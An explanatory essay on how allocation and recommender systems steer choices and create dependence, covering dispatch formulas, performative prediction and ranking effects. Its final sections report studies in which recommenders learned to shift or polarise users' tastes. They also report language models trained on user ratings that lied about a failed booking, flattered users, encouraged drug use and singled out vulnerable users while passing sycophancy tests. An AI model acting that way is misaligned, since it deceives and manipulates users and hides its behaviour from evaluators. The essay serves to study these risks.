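# How optimisation systems that allocate resources shape human choices and create dependence

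## What is a system that optimises allocation, and where do people meet one?

An allocation system is a procedure for deciding who gets which job, payment, price, loan or share of attention. Such procedures are much older than computers. A foreman who draws up a rota runs one, and so does a council that keeps a waiting list for flats. Over roughly the past two decades, firms have handed much of this work to software. The software searches for the allocation that scores best on some measured quantity, and repeats the search every few seconds for very large numbers of people.

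That quantity is the objective function. Engineers build or train the system to maximise it, as with revenue or completed trips, or to minimise it, as with minutes of waiting or unpaid loans. A constraint is a rule that every answer must obey, even if breaking it would improve the score. "One driver serves one rider at a time" is a constraint. So is a legal limit on working hours, if someone has written it into the program.

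### Two drivers and two riders

Ride-hailing gives the plainest example. Two drivers are free, two riders are waiting, and the pickup times in minutes are these:

| | Rider 1 | Rider 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 2 | 3 |
| Driver B | 4 | 9 |

A dispatcher who always matches the nearest pair first sends A to rider 1. That leaves B with a nine-minute drive to rider 2, and the two pickup times add up to 11 minutes. The only other way to serve both riders is to send A to rider 2 and B to rider 1, which takes 3 + 4 = 7 minutes. A program that minimises total pickup time will choose the second option. B then drives five minutes less, and rider 2 waits three minutes instead of nine, but A drives one minute longer and rider 1 waits two minutes longer.

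Nobody decided anything about A. An engineer wrote a rule about totals, perhaps years earlier, and A's longer drive followed from the arithmetic.

The real systems have the same structure. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes how Lyft, a North American ride-hailing firm, gathers all open requests and free drivers into a batch every few seconds. The program gives each possible pair of rider and driver a weight, a number that rates the match, then finds the set of pairs with the largest total weight. The constraints are that each rider gets at most one driver and each driver at most one rider.

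If the weight of a pair were minus its pickup minutes, the program would reach the largest possible total, zero, by serving nobody. One repair is to give each match, say, 20 points and subtract the minutes. The better assignment then scores 17 + 16 = 33, nearest-first scores 18 + 11 = 29, and serving nobody scores zero. But the program will now leave out any rider more than 20 minutes from every free car, so whoever sets the points has to judge how much driving is justified to pick up one rider.

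### Learning what a place is worth

So far, the calculation ignores where the driver will be when the trip ends, and a driver left in an empty suburb is of little use to the next rider. Lyft, Uber and DiDi, the Chinese ride-hailing firm, have all dealt with this by using reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to raise its total reward over time. The reward is a number the system receives after each action. Engineers call the system an "agent", a technical term that leaves open whether it pursues goals in any fuller sense.

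In Lyft's version, the agent is a model of a driver. Its situation is a place and a time, it can serve a request or stay idle, and its reward is the fare, or zero for idling. Training produces an estimate of how much an available driver at each place and time will go on to earn, which Lyft calls the driver's value. Azagirre and colleagues illustrate it with two drivers who log on in Oakland at 7 am. One earns $300 before stopping, and the other takes fewer trips or goes home early and earns $150. The value of being in Oakland at 7 am is the average, $225.

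The program can now weigh a trip by more than its fare. In Lyft's formula the weight is

r + (1 − p) × (γ^d × V(destination) − V(origin)),

where r is the expected fare, p the chance of a cancellation, V the value of a place at a given time, d the length of the trip, and γ a discount factor slightly below one that makes later money count for less. Take two requests in Oakland that each pay $45, and leave out discounting and cancellations. If the first ends where the value is $200, its weight is 45 + 200 − 225 = 20. If the second ends where the value is $150, its weight is −30. The fares are identical and the weights are $50 apart.

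After each match the program also moves its estimate of the starting place's value a small step towards what the trip implied. With a step of one tenth, the first trip would raise Oakland's value from $225 to $227. These estimates are all averages, so the calculation has no separate entry for a driver who wants to be home by noon or who likes the quiet suburb.

DiDi's system works similarly. Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, report that it matches drivers and orders every two seconds and updates the values it assigns to places every ten seconds. It multiplies each weight by the estimated chance that the trip will go through, then subtracts a penalty for factors such as a long pickup. Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* describes a related system, which was live in more than 400 cities by July 2025. That system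 gives idle time a reward of zero, which lowers the value of destinations where drivers tend to wait without work. Uber has since used the same estimates to position driverless cars.

Ride-hailing firms have tested how much the learning adds. Drivers and riders affect one another, so a firm cannot try a new matching rule on half of its users without disturbing the other half. Lyft instead switched the rule on and off for blocks of hours across whole regions. With the rule on, the share of requests left without a driver fell by 13%, and Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year. Uber found that driver earnings rose by 0.52% and rider cancellations fell by 2.2%. In DiDi's tests, drivers' total income rose by 1.3% on average, though it fell slightly in one small city. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the reliably measured gains at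 DiDi were only around one percent because the existing matching program was already strong. The survey also notes that learning only supplies the values, while a conventional optimiser still makes the assignments.

So most of the power over who drives where existed before the firms added machine learning. The firms ran these trials themselves and measured totals and averages. Many individual drivers could have lost out despite an overall gain of one percent.

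### Where else people meet them

Most people meet an allocation system first as customers or readers. A social media feed allocates attention by predicting how likely a user is to click, watch or reply, and ranking posts accordingly. Advertising auctions allocate the space beside those posts while the page loads, usually by combining each advertiser's bid with the predicted chance of a click. Lenders use credit scores, which estimate a person's risk of default from their records, to decide who gets a loan and at what rate. Online shops and airlines adjust prices to raise revenue or profit. Scheduling software in shops, warehouses and call centres fits shifts to forecast demand, often to keep labour costs down.

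There are decent figures for use at work, although they measure something broader than optimisation. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) defines algorithmic management as the use of software to automate, fully or partly, tasks that human managers traditionally did. Its survey asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 uses of such software, including allocating schedules, allocating tasks and assigning clients to workers. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firms had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. Among the firms surveyed, 69% of the European ones and 25% of the Japanese ones had tools that instruct workers, the group closest to allocation in the sense used here.

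Workers report much lower figures. In Eurofound's *A new world of work*, which draws on the EU agency's 2024 survey of working conditions, 16% of workers said that a computer program allocated their tasks to a large or some extent. The share was 17% for monitoring performance and 10% for setting working times. The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because the OECD counts a whole firm if it has one tool anywhere, while Eurofound asked individuals about their own work. The OECD's definition also includes software that only collects data about workers, so a digital time clock may qualify. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which surveyed workers in all 27 member states in 2024 and 2025, likewise found that digital monitoring was common and algorithmic management less so.

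Workers' answers are the better guide to who is subject to allocation by software, and they suggest about one EU worker in six. This figure doesn't measure how many are subject to an optimiser, because a program can hand out tasks by a fixed rota, and a worker may not know that an optimiser produced their schedule.

### The program, the firm and the market

When driver A gets the longer drive, there are three levels at which to look for the cause.

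The program, which is the procedure that computed the assignment, takes the weights as given. The firm chose the objective, and a different choice could have produced a different result. Suppose rider 1 pays for a premium service and the firm counts each minute of that rider's wait four times. Sending A to rider 1 now gives a weighted total wait of 4 × 2 + 9 = 17, and sending A to rider 2 gives 4 × 4 + 3 = 19. The first total is lower, so the program sends A to rider 1, although neither the map nor the program has changed.

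The market limits how freely a firm can choose its weights. Azagirre and colleagues acknowledge that if Lyft waited longer before matching each batch, it would find shorter pickups, but riders would spend more time not knowing who was coming, and some would consider other ways to travel. Raising prices when cars are scarce makes the service more reliable but loses some riders to competitors. The limit is looser where there is less competition, and a firm whose customers have nowhere else to go can choose fairly freely.

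The line between program and firm has become harder to draw, because firms now let software adjust the objective itself. The dispatch program at DoorDash, an American food-delivery firm, trades speed against batching (giving one courier several orders at once). *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation* (Wu, Hou and Xie, 2026) describes a learned policy that resets this trade-off for each store every 20 seconds, by multiplying the weight on speed by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2. In a two-week trial across some 4,000 regions, the policy raised the share of batched orders by about half a percentage point, with no significant change in delivery times. The policy picks each store's multiplier without a manager, but engineers chose the five permitted values and wrote the reward, including how heavily it penalises slow deliveries and extra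 courier time.

One part of DiDi's system decides whether to briefly hold back a possible match between a rider and a driver in case a better one turns up. Engineers used to write the reward for this decision by hand, combining completed trips, cancellations, waiting and driver effort. *ALIGN-HOLD* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with a reward that a model learns from the behaviour of riders and drivers. In a 28-day trial in five Brazilian cities, the rate of completed trips rose by 0.57% and driver income by 0.64%. The system now serves DiDi's Brazilian market.

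DiDi, rather than its users, still sets the objective, but it now does so by defining success instead of choosing weights, which makes its decision harder to see. The model learns from pairs of cases, and in every pair DiDi's rule labels the completed trip as better than the one that fell through. Under this rule, a trip that a driver accepts only because nothing else is available counts as a good match.

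The remedy for a bad outcome depends on the level that produces it. An engineer can fix a faulty program, and a firm can change its weights. But if any firm that adopted gentler weights would lose its customers to a harsher rival, neither repair will last, and the remedy has to cover the whole market, such as a law that binds every firm.

### Are markets and bureaucracies artificial intelligences?

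A market that can hold a firm to one kind of objective may itself be an older kind of optimising system. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, argues for something close to this in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022). He uses a minimal definition of intelligence, the ability to take in information, process it in a way that outsiders cannot easily follow, and produce decisions or more valuable information. Markets and bureaucracies meet this definition. Markets, bureaucracies and machine learning all reduce the world to narrow inputs (prices, entries on a form and bits, respectively) and find patterns without identifying causes. Danzig treats Uber as a hybrid because it combines software with market devices such as customer ratings.

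Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, made a similar comparison in *The Economist* in 2023. *Shoggoths amongst us* (Farrell, 2023), a longer version, traces the comparison to a 2012 essay by Shalizi. In that essay, Shalizi wrote that the first vast, inhuman systems for processing information, the self-regulating market and bureaucracy, arrived with the industrial revolution. Prices let a battery maker use what miners know about lithium without learning any of it, an advantage of markets that Friedrich Hayek pointed out. The drawback, for Farrell, is that people live at the mercy of systems that no individual mind can comprehend.

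Farrell nonetheless rejects the literal claim. Markets, bureaucracies and language models show collective tendencies that nobody in particular intends, but "none are actually intelligent", and none can make choices on its own behalf. Much of the disagreement with Danzig is over the word "intelligent". In early 2022, Danzig's comparison could also rest partly on the inability of machines to form concepts. That is now hard to argue about the best models, though it still describes a dispatch program reasonably well.

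A more serious difficulty is that a market has no written objective. Lyft's engineers can name the quantity their program maximises, but nobody can name one for the used-car market, where each buyer and seller has a separate aim. Danzig himself calls markets "mindless and purposeless".

Suppose the two riders bid for driver A, and each will pay a dollar to avoid a minute's wait. Getting A instead of B saves rider 2 six minutes and rider 1 only two, so rider 2 wins. The total wait is seven minutes again, although nobody was trying to minimise it. If rider 1 is rich enough to pay four dollars a minute, rider 1 will bid up to eight dollars, rider 2 will stop at six, and A will go to rider 1. The firm got the same result by counting rider 1's minutes four times, but somebody at the firm chose that weight, while in the auction it came from rider 1's wealth.

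A market can therefore serve the same function as an optimiser, but it isn't one in the strict sense because it has no objective function. Bureaucracies fall somewhere between the two, since a benefits office usually has a statute that states its purpose, while the clerk at the counter follows the rulebook. In practice, someone who dislikes a program's results can demand to see its objective and propose another. The auction has no objective to rewrite, so a critic would have to change the bidding rules or how much people can spend.

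### Impersonal control and dependence

The program and the auction are both forms of impersonal control, in which a process regularly shapes people's options and conduct without any person deciding what each of them shall do. In driver A's case, the engineer decided how to score assignments but did not decide that A should drive to rider 2. The effect is regular because the same rule will send A, or anyone in A's position, to the farther rider whenever that gives a better total. Drivers who notice this may start to wait in different places. They can often decline an offer, but the process still determines which offers they can choose from.

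Dependence is separate from control. A person depends on a system when they need what it supplies and have no comparable outside option. The outside option is the best they could get by leaving. For example, one driver has a salaried job and takes passengers on Saturdays, while another owes money on the car and lives in a town with a single app and few other jobs. The program treats them alike and may offer them the same trips at the same fares. It controls both while they drive, but only the second depends on it. If a rival app had operated in that town and then closed, drivers there would have become more dependent on the remaining one, even if its program and pay had not changed.

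## How can such a system steer choices without giving orders?

Even a system that only makes offers, like driver A's dispatch program, can steer people by changing which options they see, what each option pays or costs, or what they know when they choose.

### Options, payoffs and information

A social media feed steers choices by selecting which options users see. *Agentic AI* (2026) describes how platforms such as YouTube and Instagram retrieve a set of candidates from a very large stock before ranking them. Users never learn about the items that the retrieval step missed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) studies one of China's largest short-video platforms, where a typical feed runs to about 400 videos a day and the user watches around 120 of them for five seconds or more. The app presents videos directly, so the user has to consider each one at least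 briefly before scrolling on. Users are free to skip videos, but the platform picks all 400, using weights that follow from its business goals.

A system can change what an option costs. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a high interest rate because it predicts a high risk of default. On a one-year loan of $10,000, the borrower repays $10,500 at 5% interest and $12,000 at 20%. The extra $1,500 makes default more likely, so the prediction is partly self-fulfilling.

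A navigation app changes what drivers know. If it reports that a road is clear, drivers switch to that road and fill it up. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls such a prediction self-negating, while the bank's is self-fulfilling. The roads and tolls haven't changed, so the report alone has moved the traffic. The size of the effect depends on how many drivers use the app, and one with a few hundred users would barely affect the road.

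In all these cases, the system shapes the circumstances in which a person chooses but leaves the choice to them. The philosopher Michel Foucault described this form of power.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because people would react to any authoritative forecast and so change the outcome. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, found a partial answer in 1954. If the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will come true even after everyone has read it. This is because a graph of the outcome against the forecast is an unbroken curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge, which must meet the diagonal where forecast and outcome are equal.

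Perdomo and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning. Let θ stand for a model's settings, the numbers that training fixes. Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, which is the size of the model's error on a case z. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the cases come from a fixed source. Here they come from D(θ), the distribution of data that appears once a firm has put the model to use. This gives two different ideas of a good model:

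θₛ = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₛ)

θₒ = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

E means the average, and "arg min" means the settings that make that average smallest. The model θₛ is performatively stable, meaning that it has the lowest average error on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data gives the same model. The model θₒ is performatively optimal. Finding it would require judging every candidate on the data that candidate would produce and picking the one with the lowest error.

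Suppose a shopping site forecasts each shop's weekly sales and displays shops with high forecasts more prominently. For one shop,

sales = 10 + 0.5 × forecast.

If the forecast is zero, the site hides the shop, which sells 10 items to people who find it anyway. If the site starts with a forecast of 10, the shop sells 15. Engineers retrain the model on the new figure, the forecast becomes 15, and sales rise to 17.5. The next round gives 18.75. Each round halves the remaining distance to 20. The process settles there because a forecast of 20 produces sales of 20 (10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20).

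The final forecast is perfectly accurate, but only because the display that came with it produced half the sales. An auditor who compared forecasts with sales would find no error. To discover the display's effect, somebody would have to show the shop less and watch its sales fall. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable models to echo chambers because the data at a stable point never contradict the model.

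Retraining settles here because sales respond fairly weakly to the forecast. If the multiplier were 1.5 instead of 0.5, successive forecasts would be 10, 25, 47.5 and so on, growing without limit. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that retraining converges when ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, γ how sharply the loss curves as the settings change, and β how strongly the slope of the loss responds to the data. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is one half for the shop if the loss is squared error.

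A limited number of places makes the problem worse. For example, a site might have one prominent slot for two identical shops and give it to the shop with the higher sales forecast. Each shop sells 20 items with the slot and 10 without it. Shop A happens to have a good week, so its forecast rises slightly above B's and it gets the slot. A then sells 20 items and B sells 10. The retrained forecasts are 20 and 10, both correct, so A keeps the slot. One lucky week has given A a lasting advantage, because the slot itself produces the higher sales that justify giving it to A. If B had had the good week, the data would show just as clearly that B was the better shop.

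In the single-shop example, if the site's only goal is accuracy, 20 is both stable and optimal because it has no error. When outcomes are partly random, a stable forecast may not be optimal. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose, for example, that the chance of heads is 0.7 plus one fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.5. A forecast of 0.75 produces a chance of exactly 0.75, so it is stable, and its average squared error is 0.1875. The optimal forecast is about 0.83, which raises the chance only to about 0.77. It overstates the chance of heads, but its average squared error is lower, at 0.1833, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

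In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) use this difference to separate learning from steering. A firm learns when it reduces its error on people as they currently behave. It steers when it moves people towards behaviour that better suits its objective. A firm can steer without intending to. If it tries out versions of a model on random groups of users and keeps whichever scores best after launch, it will select for steering as well as for learning. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out that stable models can be far from optimal, so a firm may gain a lot by going beyond plain retraining. The theory measures changes in behaviour and does not settle whether people's wants change too.

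### People who know the score

The shop in the example did nothing to raise its forecast. Real shopkeepers would try, and so would loan applicants and job seekers who knew how a program scored them. The theory of strategic classification models this. A person whose features are x changes them to whatever x′ maximises

Δγ × f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where f(x′) is 1 if the system accepts the person and 0 if it doesn't, Δγ is how much more acceptance is worth than the person's outside option, and c is the cost of the change.

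Suppose a lender accepts credit scores of 600 and above. A loan is worth $100 more to each applicant than the next best source of money, and raising a score costs $2 per point. Anyone who starts above 550 will then pay to reach 600. If the higher scores don't make these people more likely to repay, the lender can restore its original selection by moving the threshold to 650. Only people who started at 600 or above will now qualify. But an applicant who started at 610 has to spend $80 to get a loan that used to require no effort, and one who started at exactly 600 spends the full $100 that the loan is worth to them, so they gain nothing. Hardt and colleagues show that, in a simple one-dimensional case, the lender's best threshold rises by exactly as much as people are willing to raise their scores.

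Some adaptation is real improvement, as when an applicant pays off a debt. The model also assumes that everybody knows the rule and calculates perfectly, which is rarely true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that its predictions are fragile, because stable points can disappear if some people do not respond strategically.

American law schools offer better evidence of how people and institutions behave in practice. The magazine *U.S. News & World Report*, which has no authority over the schools, has ranked them every year since 1990. During the period researchers studied, its formula gave 40% of the weight to reputation, 25% to selectivity, 20% to graduates' success in finding jobs and 15% to resources. *Do Rankings Matter?* (2006) lists ways in which schools raised their scores on these measures without improving their teaching. Some encouraged people with little chance of admission to apply,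 so that they could reject a larger share of applicants. Some temporarily hired their own unemployed graduates. Others preferred applicants with high test scores to those who were otherwise better qualified.

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed 137 law school administrators and faculty members, and most law schools had adopted strategies to manipulate their rank, according to the ABA Journal's *Law Deans Hate Rankings, but Help Perpetuate Them, Article Says*. In *Rankings and Reactivity*, Espeland and Sauder (2007) call it reactivity when people change their conduct because someone is measuring it. Espeland and Sauder (2009) write in *rating the rankings* that most educators resent the rankings but cannot ignore how a change in rank affects applications and the views of alumni and employers.

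Rankings measurably affect applicants' choices. *Do Rankings Matter?* followed schools from 1996 to 2003 and compared each school with itself over time, which removes fixed differences such as location. Among the top 50, a rise of one place brought nearly 19 more applications and increased the share of admitted students who enrolled by 0.18 percentage points. These effects are small, but about 68% of those schools changed rank in a typical year, often because of score differences that were not statistically significant. Stronger applicants then improve the figures used in the next ranking. The study found evidence of this self-fulfilling prophecy at some schools, similar to the shop and its forecast.

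One administrator described a "vicious cycle" in which students and employers both turned away after a school fell from the second tier to the third. The data only partly support this. Second-tier schools did not receive significantly more applications than third-tier schools, though a larger share of their applicants had high test scores. Schools may therefore have reacted to some effects that were smaller than they feared.

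The rankings also had defenders, including one dean who compared them to consumer ratings for cars and said deans could no longer boast about their schools unchecked. A public score can inform applicants while distorting schools, and the balance depends on how closely the score tracks what applicants need.

### How much can an operator steer?

Performative power is a measure of how far the operator of an algorithm can change its participants' behaviour or data by changing the algorithm. Hardt and colleagues define it as

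P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

with the sum running over every participant u in the population U. F is the set of actions open to the operator, z(u) is the current data on participant u, and z_f(u) is what the data would be if the operator took action f. The function "dist" measures how far apart the two are, and "sup" picks out the largest value. P is therefore the average change that the most disruptive available action would cause.

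If the site could set the shop's forecast anywhere from 0 to 20, the most disruptive change from the settled forecast of 20 would be to hide the shop, which would cut its weekly sales from 20 to 10. The site's performative power over this shop is therefore 10 sales a week. To measure this power, an investigator needs an experiment or a good substitute for one, but does not need to know the site's objective or define its market.

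The measure, P, also limits what a firm can gain by steering. Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm that only learns from existing data has an error at most 4LP above the lowest achievable, where L measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in the data. When P is close to zero, the firm gains almost nothing by steering. It resembles a price taker in economics, a seller too small to affect the market price.

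The lending example shows what raises and lowers P. A sole lender whose loan is worth $100 more than any alternative can make people climb up to 50 points. If a credit union opens and reduces that advantage to $40, nobody will climb more than 20 points. If the loan is worth no more than the alternative, even a monopolist can't make anyone climb. An outside option helps only if people can take it, and leaving a system often has drawbacks of its own.

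Personalisation works in the operator's favour. A single threshold score of 600 has no effect on someone at 500, who gives up, or on someone at 700, who already qualifies. A lender that could set a separate threshold for each applicant, just within 50 points of their current score, could get almost everyone to raise their score as far as they were willing to. Hardt and colleagues show that full personalisation of this sort maximises a monopolist's performative power.

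Competition weakens the operator's power to steer people, at least in the model. Suppose two lenders offer identical loans and applicants go to whichever requires the lower score. Each lender undercuts the other until both reach the lowest threshold at which lending does not lose money. If one then raises its threshold, its applicants go to the rival instead of improving their scores. Lowering the threshold would mean a loss, which the model rules out. So each lender's performative power is zero. This resembles Bertrand competition in economics, where two sellers of the same good are enough to push the price down to cost. Both results require perfect substitutes and customers who can switch freely, and few platforms come close to meeting either condition.

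But an applicant just below the common threshold still has to make changes to reach it. Neither lender can change that threshold alone, although the two could if they colluded, because together they would have a monopolist's power. A market can thus exert impersonal control over everyone in it even when no firm has any performative power. Performative power measures what a single operator can do to people, so it doesn't include the pressure all the operators create together.

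### A measurement in online search

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured performative power for web search. They had no access to Google's ranking program, so they built a Chrome extension that rearranged the page before the user saw it. For each new search, the extension randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the top three ordinary results, hid the advertisements and shopping boxes, or combined hiding with a swap. This took about 40 milliseconds, and in early tests users gave no sign of noticing.

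Between September 2023 and January 2024 the extension recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 people, of which 45,625 remained after cleaning. Users clicked Google's first result in 43% of cases when it appeared in its normal place. When it appeared one place lower, they clicked it in 24% of cases, a drop of 44%. When it appeared two places lower, the click rate was 27 percentage points below normal, a drop of more than half. Google's performative power over clicks on its preferred result is therefore at least 0.27, because Google could choose this arrangement or a more drastic one.

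Advertisements and shopping boxes added to the effect. On searches that would normally show a shopping box, the preferred result got 66% fewer clicks when it appeared second, with advertisements and boxes on the page, than when it appeared first without them. These searches made up only 3.2% of the data, so this figure is less certain than the others.

Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. Each ranking was therefore close to performatively stable, and an engineer who looked only at clicks would have found each one roughly right. But Google's order did contain real information, since Google's top result drew more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when the extension moved them there. Users were responding to both relevance and position, so the same click data reflected both learning and steering.

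The researchers recruited the 85 participants personally, so the sample does not represent search users at random. But the European Commission had reported a similar loss for a drop of two places in the United Kingdom. Only about 600 searches were on Bing, too few for a firm estimate. Because the extension randomised each search separately, the trial measured the top place's influence while people still trusted it. If Google put poor results first for months, some users might learn to scroll down or search elsewhere.

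The experiment grew out of an antitrust case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for demoting rival price-comparison services and favouring its own, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the ruling in 2024. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues sketch how their result could apply to such a case. Suppose a comparison site gets 80% of its referrals from Google, and 70% of those come while the site ranks in the top two. If demotion removes about 53% of the clicks the site gets in those positions, Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or roughly 30%, of the site's traffic. The 70% is an assumption, but an investigator could replace it with real traffic data.

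### Doesn't all commerce influence choice?

A baker puts the best loaves in the window, and a supermarket stacks sweets beside the till. Every price, shelf and advertisement changes what somebody buys, so even the baker has some performative power as the term is defined. The important questions are how much power a seller has and why. The baker arranges one window for everybody, and a customer who dislikes it can go to another shop. A large platform can show each visitor a different arrangement, test thousands of versions and keep the most effective one, and for some goods its customers may have no alternative.

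That rebuts the claim that nothing is new, but it doesn't show that anyone is worse off. Performative power measures the size of an effect without distinguishing benefit from harm. If Google moved a fraudulent shop from first place to third, the shop would lose about as many clicks as an honest one would, and users would benefit. The definition also counts effects an operator could cause, whether or not it ever causes them. Because the measure is an average, an action that costs one seller in a hundred its whole income can score the same as one that costs every seller 1% of its income.

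Hardt and colleagues treat power and harm as separate, and propose the measure as a way to flag cases that deserve a closer look. To assess harm, an investigator has to choose an outcome that matters to the participants, measure distance by what they gain or lose, and consider the actions the firm actually takes. This is straightforward for the loan applicants, because every point they climb costs them $2. Clicks have no such conversion. An investigator can't tell from a click whether someone who picked the second-best shop because it appeared first paid too much or found something just as good.

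## Do systems trained on reward learn to change what people want?

A click does not show whether a feed satisfied a taste the user already had or helped to form a new one, so the reward is the same in both cases. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise its total reward over time. If today's recommendation affects what the user enjoys tomorrow, the system can increase that total by changing the user's tastes.

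Suppose a feed can show one of two items each round. Item A suits the user's taste and earns a reward of 5 every time. Item B earns only 3 at first, but it changes the user's taste and earns 8 a round from then on. Over ten rounds, A earns 50 and B earns 3 + 9 × 8 = 75. A learner that counts only the next reward picks A, while one that counts all ten picks B. The second learner changes the user's taste even though nobody asked it to and taste isn't part of its objective function.

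The learner does not need to look very far ahead to prefer B, which totals 11 after two rounds, compared with 10 for A. If the rounds go on indefinitely and each counts for γ times the one before, A is worth 5/(1 − γ) and B is worth 3 + 8γ/(1 − γ). B is worth more whenever γ is above 0.4, and Lyft's dispatch formula uses a γ slightly below one.

The argument assumes that B changes the user's taste and that the new taste yields more reward. It also assumes that training runs long enough for the learner to try B repeatedly and connect the later rewards of 8 with the early reward of 3.

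### What the simulations found

The obvious protection is to train the learner to consider only immediate reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that this is harder than it seems. In one test, a learner chooses each round between an action that gives half a point more now and one that adds a full point to the next round's reward. A learner that considers only the current round should always take the extra half point, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

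The researchers then added an outer loop, which trains many copies of the learner in parallel and regularly overwrites the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. In large populations, the learners now often gave up the half point to invest in the next round, although the rule inside each copy still gave no weight to future rewards. Copies that happened to invest had higher scores when the loop compared them, so the loop kept them. A firm runs much the same loop when it keeps whichever version of a feed scores best after launch. Even without an outer loop, a common method called Q-learning, set to give no weight to future rewards, kept investing in three runs out of five.

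Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news site. Showing an article raised a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article came back less often. With the outer loop, the recommender learned faster and predicted clicks more accurately, while readers' interests drifted faster and further. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, the loop caused extra drift only in those that were right more than 60% of the time, so weak recommenders did not learn to increase the drift. The site typically ended up with a single type of reader.

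*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) tested a learner that optimised over a longer period. It recommended 30 posts to each simulated user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source for each post. A "strong left" user initially clicked left-wing posts with probability 0.4 and the others with probability 0.1. Seeing posts from the opposing side made users more likely to click their own side's posts, up to a probability of 0.75.

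Thirty left-wing posts at the starting rate would get an average of 12 clicks from this user. If eight right-wing posts were enough to raise the rate to its maximum, showing those eight and then 22 left-wing posts would get 0.8 + 16.5 = 17.3 clicks. The learner found a similar strategy. It inferred the user's side during about the first quarter of the session, showed mostly opposing posts in the second quarter, and spent the second half showing posts the user now clicked more often. It used the same strategy on right-wing users, with the sides swapped, but not on centrists, because nothing it showed them changed their tastes.

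But the gain was small. A crude rule that recommended sources at random for ten rounds, then always recommended the most-clicked one, received similar rewards, partly because its random phase also polarised some users by chance. Training still repeatedly produced the manipulative strategy.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues measured how much worse off such a strategy leaves users. Their simulated users could drift towards tastes that were easier to satisfy from the feed. Users with certain tastes also chose more predictably, which allowed higher engagement. The researchers scored each recommender's results by users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under a random feed.

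| Score by | Short-sighted | Far-sighted | Far-sighted, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender scored best on engagement, which a platform can observe, and worst on the other two measures. It moved most users toward similar tastes, and the short-sighted one did the same to a lesser degree. For the last column, Carroll and colleagues added the measures in the two lower rows to the training objective. Those scores recovered, as expected now that the system was maximising them, but engagement fell by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but few platforms would agree.

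In each of these studies, the researchers wrote the rule that determines how users change. Krueger and colleagues say they built the shifts into their simulation, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which manipulation would increase reward. The simulations therefore show that ordinary training will lead a system to change users' tastes if doing so increases reward. Other evidence is needed to show whether real people's tastes can be changed this way, and how much that would increase reward.

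### Language models trained on users' approval

The same question applies to chatbots, because developers can train them on user ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small open language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. Before this training, the models had already been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all cases. Within a few rounds, they encouraged drug use when users wanted encouragement, agreed with extreme political opinions, and told customers that a failed booking had succeeded.

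Most of this behaviour is flattery and lying, which leave the user's wants unchanged. The therapy conversations lasted a single turn, so changing a user could not earn the model any later reward. Instead, it earned reward by finding users who would reward bad advice. When only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from hints about their character and gave everyone else appropriate answers. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

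The booking task came closer to item B. After Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying and instead began asking whether the customer really wanted to go to New York in such weather. A customer who no longer wants the ticket won't complain that the booking failed. In a further task, undecided users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks because users who went ahead gave higher ratings afterwards. The researchers concede that this set-up was unrealistic.

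They also tried training over conversations of up to ten turns, where the theory predicts more manipulation, and found no significant increase. Training was unstable at that length, so the result is weak evidence either way.

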